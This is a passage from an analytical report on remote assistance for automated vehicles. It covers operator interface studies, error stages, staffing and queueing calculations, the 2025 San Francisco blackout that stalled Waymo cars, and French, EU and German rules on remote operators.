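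A more direct method is to stop the scene and ask the operator what is in it. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, consider such interruptions useful on a closed track but unsuitable on public roads, where they recommend eye trackers or ratings by an observer. The questions can also prompt operators to consider things they had missed. An operator asked "Is anything coming towards you?" will think of the oncoming lane even if she had ignored it until then. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this problem by asking ten people to watch eight driving videos and describe, in their own words, what was happening and what could happen next. Such descriptions are harder to score, and people may not mention everything they noticed.

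### The ROADS study

*Introducing ROADS*, by Colley and colleagues, tested how people cope with several requests at once. Simulated cars approached motorway road works at about 120 km/h and needed a remote operator to guide them through. The participants worked at a single screen with a mouse and keyboard, using three methods:

- **Path planning:** choosing one of the paths that the software suggests.
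- **Waypoint guidance:** clicking points that the software joins into a path.
- **Trajectory guidance:** drawing the path by dragging the mouse.

The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but they followed any path they received without checking whether it led out of the road works.

The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote control. Each used every method with one, two, three and four simultaneous requests, for a total of 30 requests per person, and the order of the conditions varied. Participants had 120 seconds to resolve all the requests in a trial. To resolve one, they had to get the car 600 metres down the road. The car had already planned the first 200 metres, which it would cover in six seconds at 120 km/h, so with four requests some cars were likely to stop and wait.

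| Measure | Path planning | Waypoint guidance | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 20-point scale) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Deviation from the lane centre, added up over the route | 95.7 | 131.8 | 129.7 |
| Preference | First | Second | Third |

Path planning had a significant advantage over both other methods on every measure in the table. Part of this advantage came from the task, in which a request took at least three inputs with path planning, seven with waypoints and ten with drawn trajectories, unless participants changed the zoom. The software's suggested paths may also have kept closer to the lane centre than hand-made ones, in which case the lower deviation is a poor measure of the operator's judgement.

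The number of requests affected the results as follows:

| Measure | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (20-point scale) | 5.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Lane deviation, added up over time for all cars | 168 | 355 | 566 | 686 |
| The same, divided by the number of cars | 168 | 178 | 189 | 171 |
| Average lane deviation, added up over the route | 100 | 117 | 134 | 125 |

Workload rose most between one request and two. Total lane deviation roughly quadrupled from one request to four, mainly because there were four times as many cars. The last row, a fairer comparison, shows an increase of 17% to 34% over a single request.

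The clearest sign of overload was the number of requests that participants failed to resolve in time. These failures increased with the number of requests and were most common with trajectory guidance, where they rose sharply at four requests. The effects of the method, the number of requests and their interaction were all significant (p < 0.001), although the test statistics imply that this analysis covered only 20 of the 23 participants.

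The researchers measured "neglected time", which is how long a stopped car waited before the participant attended to it, but did not report how long requests took to resolve. Neglected time was shortest with path planning and longest with trajectory guidance regardless of the number of requests, and it varied most between participants when they had four. It is arguably the more useful measure for traffic behind a stopped car, but it does not show whether a request was slow because the operator was thinking or because she was struggling with the mouse.

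The study's conclusions about satisfaction do not match its results. Its summary states that path planning led to lower satisfaction, and its discussion states that participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one. But according to the results section, lower scores on the satisfaction scale are better. Path planning had the lowest score (−1.20, compared with −0.52 for waypoints and −0.01 for drawing), so participants found it the most satisfying. One request also scored better than two. Colley and colleagues give satisfaction as one reason that two simultaneous requests may be ideal, but that reason fails if the results section describes the scale correctly.

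Participants' comments also bear on whether interfaces should hide actions. One participant asked for a way to make the car reverse, and another wanted the view to jump to the end of the path. Both functions already existed, and everyone had been introduced to the system and had time to practise. The car's backward paths appeared only while the participant held down the shift key. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from people doing remote assistance rather than office work.

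The main limitation is that path planning always offered at least one correct path. The researchers acknowledge that real software may suggest poor paths, and they recommend waypoints as a fallback. The experiment therefore shows that choosing from good suggestions is quick and easy. It did not test whether participants would notice a bad suggestion, which is probably hardest when four cars are waiting.

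### An earlier comparison by experts

A year earlier, *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) had compared six methods without testing any operators. A disengagement happens when the automated driving system switches itself off, for example because it cannot find a path. Eight experts from research and industry watched simulated videos of five such situations and rated how well each method would work.

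The researchers counted three of the methods as remote driving. With direct control, the operator steers and brakes without help. With shared control, software can override the operator to avoid a collision. The third was trajectory guidance, which they assumed had no collision avoidance. The remote assistance methods were waypoint guidance, collaborative planning (choosing a suggested path, as in the ROADS study) and perception modification, in which the operator corrects what the software has perceived. The table gives some of the rankings, where 1 is the best.

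| Method | Risk from operator error | Mental demand | Passing a parked car across a solid line | Turning left through traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Shared control | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Trajectory guidance | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Waypoint guidance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Collaborative planning | 1 | 2 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| Perception modification | 3 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |

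The experts favoured remote assistance for the parked car, which resembles the fallen branch, and remote driving for the left turn, where gaps in traffic open and close. Half of them thought perception modification could not solve the left turn because there was no perception error to correct. Shared control ranked first overall, with collaborative planning and perception modification tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend a system that combines all three.

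To assess the risk from operator error, the researchers asked how much danger a wrong input would add. They reasoned that ordinary safety measures, such as time to collision, would come out the same for every method if all of them eventually sent the car along the same path. The experts rated remote assistance as safer on this measure because the operator is less involved. The Austin case, where a single "No" was enough to create danger, is a reason to treat that rating with caution. The rankings record the experts' expectations, and the researchers want to test all six methods in a real system.

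### Correcting an object, drawing a path or setting waypoints

In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml tested three interaction methods with 18 people aged 19 to 35. Participants watched six real driving scenes, filmed on a rainy day, and responded with a pen on a touchscreen. Depending on the method, they labelled an obstacle as free space, a static object or a moving one, drew a path around it, or set waypoints.

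| Measure | Correcting the object | Drawing a path | Setting waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 28 s | 34 s | 36 s |
| Workload (1 to 21) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Usability (average rating) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Correcting the object caused significantly less workload than the other methods, although the paper's summary reports no significant difference. The differences in time could be due to chance (p = 0.135). Participants also became faster over time, partly because they saw the same six scenes with each method.

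In one study, participants rated drawing a path as significantly more usable than setting waypoints, which was also the least popular method. The ROADS study found the reverse order. The equipment and the task may explain the difference, since drawing a short line around one obstacle with a pen is easier and less tedious than dragging a mouse to steer several cars through 600 metres of road works. A company should therefore test these methods with its own screens and typical requests before adopting either study's ranking.

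Nick and colleagues also asked participants to rate how relevant each type of information had been. Every participant gave the front camera view the maximum of 7. The side mirrors averaged 5.0, speed 2.6 and the map 1.7. These ratings come from six scenes in which the dashboard never changed and no sensor failed, so they are weak evidence for removing the map from an operator's screen.

The study did not report whether the answers were right, so even the dangerous error of labelling a real obstacle as free space would have counted as a quick, low-effort answer.

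### Remote driving against remote assistance

Direct comparisons of remote driving and remote assistance are rare. In their review, Brecht and colleagues found only one, a 2023 dissertation by Feiler, in which correcting the car's perception put less mental load on operators than direct control. They also cite studies in which shared control reduced collisions compared with direct control, and a simulation in which trajectory guidance was less affected by delay but took longer. Workload scores from separate studies cannot replace direct comparisons because the scales and tasks differ.

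Researchers also look for ways to make remote driving easier. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) separated the choice of path from the choice of speed and compared several input devices using a miniature vehicle. A miniature vehicle can have real collisions without hurting anyone, so it is a useful step between a simulator and a road. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) has studied in real driving whether remote drivers benefit from feeling the vehicle's movements, which video does not convey.

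In *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator experiment on delay, participants who noticed a change in delay that they hadn't been told about seemed more frustrated. The paper still judges their driving good enough, and calls for studies in real operation. Displaying the current delay and announcing when it changes is a simple remedy for the frustration.

### Idle time, interruptions and sudden takeovers

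Most experiments keep participants busy. Nick and colleagues left three to eight seconds between requests, and in the workplace experiment by Schrank and colleagues each request came after about 25 seconds of automated driving. A working operator may wait much longer and then have to solve a difficult problem.

In *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, Walocha, Valerio and colleagues (2025) had participants handle simple and complex requests at high and low frequency, using a mock-up of a remote assistance screen in a simulator. When requests were frequent and complex, participants took longer to complete them and made more errors. When requests were infrequent, participants took longer to start on one after a break. Performance was worst on several measures when requests were complex and infrequent.

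The researchers attribute this last result to the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who have had little to do are slow to regain awareness of the situation. Participants who receive fewer requests may also get less practice, which could contribute. Either way, fewer requests do not automatically make an operator's work safer. As the software learns to handle routine cases alone, operators may get fewer requests and a larger share of hard ones, the combination that produced the worst results.

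In this experiment, heart rate changed with the frequency of requests, but the recordings in *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* did not change significantly with the memory task. A sensor that detects one kind of workload may therefore miss another.

The length of the wait between requests and its predictability may have separate effects. *NAVI Research Poster* (2025) describes a simulator for robotaxi requests that can vary the length of the wait, its predictability and the similarity of the requests, but the project has produced only preliminary data so far. Its example of a long wait is 15 seconds, which tests the pace of work more than boredom.

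Research on drivers inside automated cars offers some indirect evidence. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), a study of smells and sounds that prompt drivers to take over, put participants through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving to make them less alert. It argues that the time until a driver first touches the controls is an incomplete measure, because a fast reaction can lead to a badly coordinated manoeuvre. Similarly, a remote operator who clicks "Accept" within six seconds has noticed the request but may still know nothing about conditions on the street.

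Interruptions also cause attention residue, in which part of a person's mind stays on the previous task. *Will drivers cognitively disengage from previous tasks* (2026) identified nine possible causes through interviews and tested six in an experiment with drivers taking over from automation. Driving demand, situational motivation and a tendency to let the mind wander predicted how much residue drivers reported. A remote operator who turns from a frightened passenger in one car to a blocked lane in another could have the same difficulty. A short summary of the new scene might help her more than an immediate list of actions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

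Sudden takeovers are the hardest case for remote operators. *Introducing ROADS* cites a 2021 report by Cummings and colleagues, which concluded that expecting a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds would be unsafe. The takeovers they considered safe were at speeds below 10 mph or after the vehicle had pulled onto the shoulder. Tesla's limits on remote driving are broadly consistent with this.

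Handing control back to the vehicle can also go wrong. The same paper describes an earlier project, HAVOC, in which 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and dealt with five events, two of them by driving remotely. Participants complained that they could not see all around the truck and did not know when it could take over again. An operator who does not know this may release control too early, which leaves the vehicle without a driver, or keep it too long and work against the vehicle's software. In response to the complaints, the ROADS screen displayed a message when a car could drive independently again.

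### Sorting errors by stage

An operator can make a mistake when she looks at the scene, interprets it, decides what to do, enters her decision or watches what happens next. The table lists experimental findings for each stage and the interface measures that address them.

| Stage | What experiments have recorded | Interface measure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing something | More collisions in fog without boxes around road users | Boxes, warnings close to the hazard, a required look at the relevant view |
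| Misreading it | Interventions for vehicles that were only letting passengers in or out | The reason for the stop in words, the camera image beside the software's interpretation |
| Choosing wrongly | Collisions while overtaking, with and without advice | The consequence on the button, removal of high-risk actions, approval in stages |
| Pressing wrongly | No counts for remote assistance | Fixed and well-separated buttons, a confirmation that names the car and the action |
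| Failing to watch the result | No counts for remote assistance | A view that stays open until the manoeuvre ends, a stop button |

The collisions in fog come from the German Aerospace Center's left-turn experiment, the needless interventions from Bogg and Birrell, and the overtaking collisions from the test of the TeleOperator Advisor. Placing them in the table involves some guesswork, because a participant who turned left into a car may not have seen it or may have misjudged its speed. Similarly, an overtaking collision can result from poor steering as well as a poor decision.

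Participants in the ROADS study probably knew about the requests they left unresolved but ran out of time, since all the requests appeared together in a list on the screen. Although the researchers call these requests missed, they do not belong under "missing something". Faster input or a second operator would have helped, but a louder alert would not.

The ROADS software also kept some slips out of the data by rejecting waypoints that would have required too sharp a turn and blocking hectic back-and-forth mouse movements. The study did not report how often this happened, although those counts would have been the most direct evidence of slips in any of these experiments.

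Errors in the final stage may be common when operators handle several cars. The ROADS screen showed at most two cars at a time, so with four requests at least two were always out of sight. The researchers regret that they provided no quick way to cancel a path and stop the car. The experts rated perception modification lowest for controllability, partly because an operator cannot easily change an instruction once the car has received it.

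An experimenter could separate the stages by combining several measures. Suppose an operator at the fallen branch sends "Pass on the left" while a van is approaching. If an eye tracker shows that she never looked at the oncoming lane, she missed the van. If she looked but reports that the van was parked, she misread the scene. If she knew it was moving and thought there was enough time, she chose wrongly. If she says she meant to press "Wait", it was a slip. If the lane was clear when she answered but she had moved on to another car by the time the van appeared, she failed to watch the result. The experimenter would have to question her immediately, before the outcome affects her memory.

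### Dangerous errors are too rare to count

The 23 participants in the ROADS study faced 690 requests in total. If operators made one dangerous error in every 1,000 requests, an experiment of that size would have a 50% chance of recording none. Even a result of zero dangerous errors would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one in 230.

Comparing two interfaces takes far more data. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates, the number of requests needed for each interface is roughly:

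requests = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Researchers would need about 47,000 requests per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a new screen halves the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. At 30 seconds each, that is nearly 400 hours of uninterrupted answering per screen. The true number would be higher because answers from the same person tend to resemble one another.

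Researchers can reduce the number of answers they need by making the scenes harder. If operators make errors in 20% of the scenes with one screen and 10% with the other, about 200 answers per screen are enough to detect the difference. Such a test can show which screen is better at preventing those errors, but not how often they would occur on the road. People who meet a trap in every fifth scene also become suspicious, so the results would be weak evidence of how an operator behaves after approving a hundred harmless requests.

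The choice of participants can bias results in either direction. Schrank and colleagues tested engineers who had the qualifications that German law requires but who explored the workplace for only five to ten minutes before a guided run through the tasks. Trained operators would probably be faster and make fewer slips. But newcomers in a session of an hour or two are alert and curious, and have had no time to become habituated to warnings or to trust the software too much. Tener and Lanir's participants were experienced, but they clicked through still images.

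The participants' answers had no serious consequences. Those in the ROADS study received 15 euros, and the worst result of choosing a bad path was a simulated traffic jam. People may take more risks when no one can get hurt, or concentrate harder because an experimenter is watching.

Companies can count rare errors much more easily than researchers running experiments can, because their operators answer real requests every day. They would need reviewers to judge a random sample of answers. If they reviewed only the answers that led to a crash or complaint, they would miss wrong answers that the car rejected or that did no harm.

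## How many vehicles one operator can serve

A vehicle's request may have to wait while every operator is busy with other vehicles, so even a correct answer can come too late. The wait depends on how often requests come in, how closely they cluster and how long each one takes to answer, so no single ratio of vehicles to operators suits every fleet.

The average number of busy operators equals the number of requests per minute times the minutes each one takes. If a fleet sends six requests a minute and each takes one minute, six operators are busy on average, whether the fleet has 60 cars or 6,000.

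Requests that arrive in clusters can wait longer, even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose ten operators receive an average of six requests a minute, and each request takes one operator exactly one minute. If a request arrives every ten seconds, none has to wait. If 30 arrive together every five minutes, the operators take ten immediately, ten a minute later and ten a minute after that, so the average wait is one minute. The operators are busy 60% of the time in both cases.

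### Fan-out

Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can run at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it as:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. A car that drives for 59 minutes between one-minute requests has a fan-out of 60, meaning that one operator could in theory serve 60 such cars.

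The formula describes an ideal case in which the robots are alike and never need help at the same moment. It also treats interaction time as fixed, although Olsen and Goodrich's early experiments suggested that the effort of interacting grows with the number of robots. The operator has to choose which robot to help, then work out what is happening around it. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this reorientation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. A high neglect time can also be misleading, because a slower robot takes longer to reach its next difficulty. Running robotaxis very slowly might reduce the number of operators needed per hour, but the fleet would also carry fewer passengers.

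Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that vehicles spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes the time a vehicle queues while the operator helps another, and any delay before she notices that it needs her. If the car in the example waits one minute for each answer, its fan-out falls from 60 to about 30. Waiting doesn't occupy the operator, but Cummings and Mitchell count it because the vehicle performs badly while it waits. They present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. The formula takes waiting time as an input, but waiting time depends on how many vehicles share the operator.

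They tested the idea with 12 people, most of whom had flying experience. Each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and the other with 13. They compared four versions of a planning aid, with three participants using each. In the busier session, including waiting time in the calculation reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid. Most of the waiting came from problems that participants hadn't noticed. One aid displayed upcoming busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in rearranging the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help immediately.

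A robotaxi that sends a request should avoid much of this unnoticed waiting, although an operator may still not notice that a car hasn't moved after she answers. Groups of three are also too small to justify applying the percentages to robotaxis. Cummings and Mitchell cite a figure that may be more useful for staffing. In earlier studies, operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

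### A queue with ten operators

Queueing theory can estimate how long a vehicle waits for an operator. In a hypothetical example, ten operators receive six requests a minute at random moments and spend an average of 60 seconds on each. Any operator can answer any request, and they take the oldest first. The operators are busy 60% of the time on average.

The standard formula for such a queue, Erlang C, was developed for telephone traffic. With *c* operators and an average of *a* operators' worth of work, it gives the chance that a new request finds everyone busy:

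P(wait) = *T* / (*S* + *T*)

*T* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*)

*S* = Σ *a*^*k* / *k*!, for *k* from 0 to *c* − 1

average wait = P(wait) × time per request / (*c* − *a*)

With *c* = 10 and *a* = 6, *T* is about 41.7 and *S* about 369.6. The chance of waiting is therefore about 10%, and the average wait is 0.101 × 60 / 4, or 1.5 seconds. The table shows the effect of adding a 15-second confirmation to every request.

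| Measure | Without confirmation | With confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 60 s | 75 s |
| Time operators are busy | 60% | 75% |
| Requests that have to wait | 10% | 31% |
| Average wait over all requests | 1.5 s | 9.2 s |
| Requests that wait more than a minute | 0.2% | 4% |

The confirmation takes 15 seconds and also makes each car wait almost eight seconds longer in the queue. Counting only the seconds an operator spends on the confirmation therefore underestimates the delay. If only one request in ten needs confirmation, the average wait rises to just 1.8 seconds, which is another reason to reserve confirmations for risky actions.

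Now suppose requests triple to 18 a minute. Without the confirmation, ten operators answer ten a minute, so the backlog grows by eight a minute. After half an hour, 240 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 24 minutes. With the confirmation, the operators answer only eight a minute, so the backlog reaches 300 in the same half hour, and a new request waits more than 37 minutes.

The queue also remains after the surge ends. When requests fall back to six a minute, operators without the confirmation can clear four old requests a minute and catch up in an hour, while those with it can clear only two a minute and need two and a half hours.

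A real queue would grow less steadily. A stopped car may not send further requests, and some cars solve their problem while they wait. But a stopped car can block others, which then send requests too.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, leaving Waymo's cars waiting at dark traffic lights for operators' confirmations. According to Waymo's filing with the state regulator, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had no notable trouble for the first few hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

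Requests surged from about 5 p.m., as cars met more and more dark traffic signals. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told city supervisors that the scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at dark intersections had together slowed the responses, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

The backlog more likely came from requests arriving close together than from the day's total. If each of 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, 70 operators, the number Waymo reported two months later, could have answered them all in 100 minutes with no other work. Spread evenly over 11 hours, that would have taken only 15% of their time. The operators were also serving other cities, perhaps only some were certified for this type of request, and cars in gridlock may have needed help more than once.

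Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and found them effective in smaller outages. With a larger fleet, the same rule sent operators far more questions at once, creating a bottleneck.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. In its summary, the authority also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to come from Waymo's count of 1,593 stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

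Waymo's hotline for emergency services also backed up. City staff called it 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in remote assistance requests had slowed the hotline. The delay was especially harmful because the callers could have told Waymo which cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and said the company should have stopped as soon as its cars had problems, according to Newsday. Waymo's representatives said the power company had been too optimistic about when electricity would be restored, and they had wanted passengers to finish their trips. In the ten-operator example, waiting 55 minutes to act would leave a backlog of 440 requests.

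Waymo told the supervisors that, besides the surge alert and blackout marking described earlier, it had created a triage system to prioritise operational problems and given hotline staff more training. Marking a blackout could prevent many requests because each car no longer has to establish separately that the signals are out, though it still has to check whether its own intersection is clear.

Outsiders cannot check how well these changes would work in another blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo first withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. Waymo released its count of stops three weeks later. At the supervisors' hearing in March, the company still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

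### What 70 operators for 3,000 cars can show

The website Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio of about 70 operators on duty to 3,000 cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. It notes that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles.

The ratio does rule out continuous remote driving. Waymo also reported more than four million miles a week, or about 23,800 an hour. If its cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at any time, or 23 for each operator. Operators working without pause on one car at a time could attend to only about 4% of the driving time.

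The number of operators doesn't show how often they step in, because a short answer takes little time but can determine what a car does next. The table shows three combinations that would all fit 70 operators and four million miles a week.

| Time per request (invented) | Time operators are busy (invented) | Requests answered per hour | Miles per answered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60% | 15,120 | 1.6 |
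| 1 minute | 60% | 2,520 | 9 |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 168 | 142 |

Waymo's vehicles drive about ten miles per ride, based on its weekly figures, including miles without a passenger. With the same staffing, operators could therefore be giving about six answers per ride or one answer every 14 rides.

An older estimate shows how uncertain the rate of requests is. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a calculation by Goodall that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. He assumed five-minute requests and one request per 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. At that rate, 1,600 moving cars would send four requests an hour and take up a third of one operator's time. Waymo has 70 operators on duty, so either its cars now send requests far more often, or the operators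 have a great deal of other work or spare time. A disengagement in a test car also differs from a request for confirmation.

Knowing how often vehicles request help would answer much of the question of how many one operator can serve, but all seven companies refused to give Markey that rate. Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that figures from different companies could mislead because no standard defines them. Waymo called the number "not material", according to TechYes, though the company keeps detailed records.

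May Mobility has a point about definitions, since one company might count every request while another leaves out those that the car resolves before anyone answers. But companies could publish both counts along with the definition, and a changing rate is a reason to publish it regularly. Waymo's position is harder to defend after a surge in requests left its cars standing at intersections. To judge whether a company has enough operators, outsiders would need the time per answer and the longest waits during busy periods, as well as the rate.

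Remote driving allows far fewer vehicles per operator, because the operator is occupied for as long as she steers. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models remotely driven trucks, and in it losses rose steeply when there were fewer than 0.6 operators per truck, or more than about 1.7 trucks per operator. Waymo has 43 cars per operator, but the difference is weak evidence about which company has the better software.

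### Shorter queues and safer waits

The easiest remedy is to answer urgent requests first. If a fifth of the requests in the queue with confirmations are urgent and operators always take those next, urgent requests wait 2.7 seconds on average and the others 10.8 seconds, instead of 9.2 seconds for everyone. Priority doesn't increase the number of answers, though. If three of 18 requests a minute are urgent, operators can answer only seven of the other 15, and the backlog still grows by eight a minute.

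The difficulty is deciding which cases are urgent. Olsen and Goodrich compare showing robots to the operator in a fixed rotation, letting her choose, and having software rank them by need. A rotation can keep an urgent case waiting, and choosing takes more effort as the number of robots grows. Ranking by software saves that effort, but it can work less well than a rotation if the software measures need poorly. In their example, software that ranks robots by lack of progress keeps returning the operator to a robot that she cannot help because its wheel is broken. Software should likewise refer a robotaxi with a flat tyre to a field crew and remove it from the operators' queue. It should move a car that is blocking an ambulance to the front, even if the car has waited for only five seconds.

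Pooling operators also shortens waits. If the ten operators work as two teams of five, and each team receives three requests a minute that take one minute each, the average wait is 7.1 seconds. In a single team it is 1.5 seconds, because nobody sits idle while a request waits for the other team. But operators in a shared pool need to know the rules of more cities, and restricting tools to certified staff splits the pool again. A surge in requests from San Francisco would also delay answers to cars in Phoenix.

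Adding operators can restore the spare capacity that confirmations use up. With 12 operators instead of ten, the average wait with confirmations falls from 9.2 seconds to 1.6. Covering the tripled demand takes far more people, because even without confirmations it would keep 18 operators constantly busy. On an ordinary day with six requests a minute, a team of 20 would be busy only 30% of the time. That is expensive, and long idle periods can make operators slower to respond to difficult requests.

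Reserve operators who log on only in an emergency would cost less, but a backlog would build up before they started. If ten joined after 20 minutes, 160 requests would already be waiting. The larger team would answer 20 requests a minute while 18 arrived, so clearing the backlog would take another 80 minutes. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for Waymo to be able to expand its workforce in emergencies. The company would have to train and certify these reserve operators in advance.

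Sending fewer requests can work faster. Suppose 12 of the 18 requests a minute are confirmations at dark signals, and marking the blackout removes nine of those. The remaining nine requests a minute would keep ten operators busy 90% of the time. Once any backlog has gone, the average wait would be 40 seconds, which is uncomfortable, but the queue would not keep growing. However, operators would no longer catch errors in the crossings they don't see. A company could limit that risk by dropping the confirmation only where the car has a clear view of all the approaches.

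Cars could also request help earlier. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a system in which a car simulates several possible futures before it reaches a difficulty and sends them as a batch to a group of operators. Their answers are ready when the car arrives, and several people can judge the same scene for reliability. This reduces waiting on the road but gives operators more work. If six one-minute requests arrived every minute and each went to two operators, a team of ten would have 12 minutes of work for every 10 it could complete, and would fall behind. The paper therefore bases staffing on the probability that these batches exceed the operators' capacity.

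When cars have to queue for an operator, where they wait affects how much harm the delay causes. Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits from one that just pauses. A car that may need help crossing a dark intersection could pull over before reaching it. This needs free kerb space and delays the passenger, but a ten-minute wait at the kerb is much less harmful than one in a traffic lane. Long waits also use energy. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours.

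A company can also take cars off the road before the queue forms, though it then gives fewer rides. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had already reduced its fleet when a storm reached San Francisco that day, and that it paused the service at about 11 a.m. Campbell's (2026) *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* reports that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck at once, but each car still on the road needs a safe place to stop.

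## What laws and standards require

European and American rules on automated driving do not appear to limit how many vehicles one operator may serve, although Chinese rules long did. Companies in Europe and America therefore set that number themselves, and they also design most of the interface. The binding rules mainly specify who may instruct a vehicle and who counts as driving it, though some also cover what the operator must see and what the vehicle must record. None of the rules described here requires a greyed-out button, a warning beside a risky action or a second click to confirm a U-turn.

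### France: instructions and commands

A 2021 French decree (No. 2021-873) lists what a remote operator may do. The operator can switch the automated driving system on or off, tell it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approve a manoeuvre it proposes, or change the route and stops. A separate ordinance reserves these tasks for authorised people who hold a driving licence for the vehicle's category.

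The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding paper, distinguishes an instruction from a direct command. The system must take an instruction into account, but it remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre and for people's safety during it. The same applies when the operator approves the system's own proposal. At the fallen branch, the car would therefore still have to check for the van after she approved its proposal.

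The paper also distinguishes decisions about hazards from decisions about the service. Sending a shuttle down a side street to avoid a danger ahead counts as remote intervention because the operator is reacting to traffic within seconds, but skipping a stop where nobody is waiting does not. The ministry puts the boundary at roughly ten or twenty seconds and admits that some cases fall in between.

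The ministry also points out that zooming in on the branch with a camera that the car uses for driving changes what the car perceives and could introduce an error. It suggests allowing this only while the automated driving system is inactive, or giving the operator separate cameras. Manufacturers told the ministry that such functions were not yet ready for use, but the concern also applies to relabelling an object, which changes the car's picture of the scene more directly than zooming does.

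On workload, the paper only cautions that giving operators more ways to intervene in the vehicle's connections and roadside equipment adds to their mental load and creates cybersecurity risks.

### The European Union and Germany

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force, sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. It allows a "remote intervention operator" to help the vehicle but not to drive it. The Commission has so far allowed most fully automated vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for automated valet parking and added technical requirements for it.

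According to the French ministry's paper, the 2022 regulation requires a vehicle whose safety depends on a remote operator to have cameras or similar equipment that let the operator assess the situation inside and around it. Passengers in such a vehicle must be able to call the operator, and the operator must be able to open a powered door. An event recorder must store the vehicle's requests and the operator's inputs.

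The regulation's rules on restarting are the closest it comes to a confirmation gate. A vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone, and a similar rule applies after a crash. But the vehicle's own self-checks can supply that confirmation, so the rule doesn't guarantee that a person looks at the scene.

Approval authorities must also assess the consequences of errors or misunderstandings by the remote operator. The required tests include scenarios in which the operator overrides the automated driving system, and the scenarios should also cover the operator's absence. An authority could use these provisions to ask what a car would do if an operator wrongly answered "No" to a question about a school bus. The authority would be judging the result, so the company could choose to prevent the error with a warning, a second operator or better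 software. Guidance on the regulation's remote management section appeared in early 2025, according to the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (2025).

German law is more specific about the operator's decision. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, calls the remote operator the "technical supervision" and covers a situation almost identical to the fallen branch. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, propose manoeuvres and send the operator the data needed to judge them. It may carry out a manoeuvre once the operator has approved it.

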